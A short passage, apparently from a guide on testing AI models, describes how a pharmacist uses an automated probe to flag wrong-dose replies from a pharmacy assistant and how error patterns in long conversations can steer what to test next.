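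Reading 200 replies at one minute each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes per release, or about 87 hours a year. With the probe, the pharmacist reads the flagged replies and a small sample of the others, and has more time to explore.

The scan can also help the pharmacist decide what to test next. If most of the wrong doses occur in long conversations, the assistant may be losing track of details that customers mentioned early. The pharmacist could then spend the next session on other early details that matter later, such as pregnancy or an allergy, and the tester could turn any new failures into further probes.
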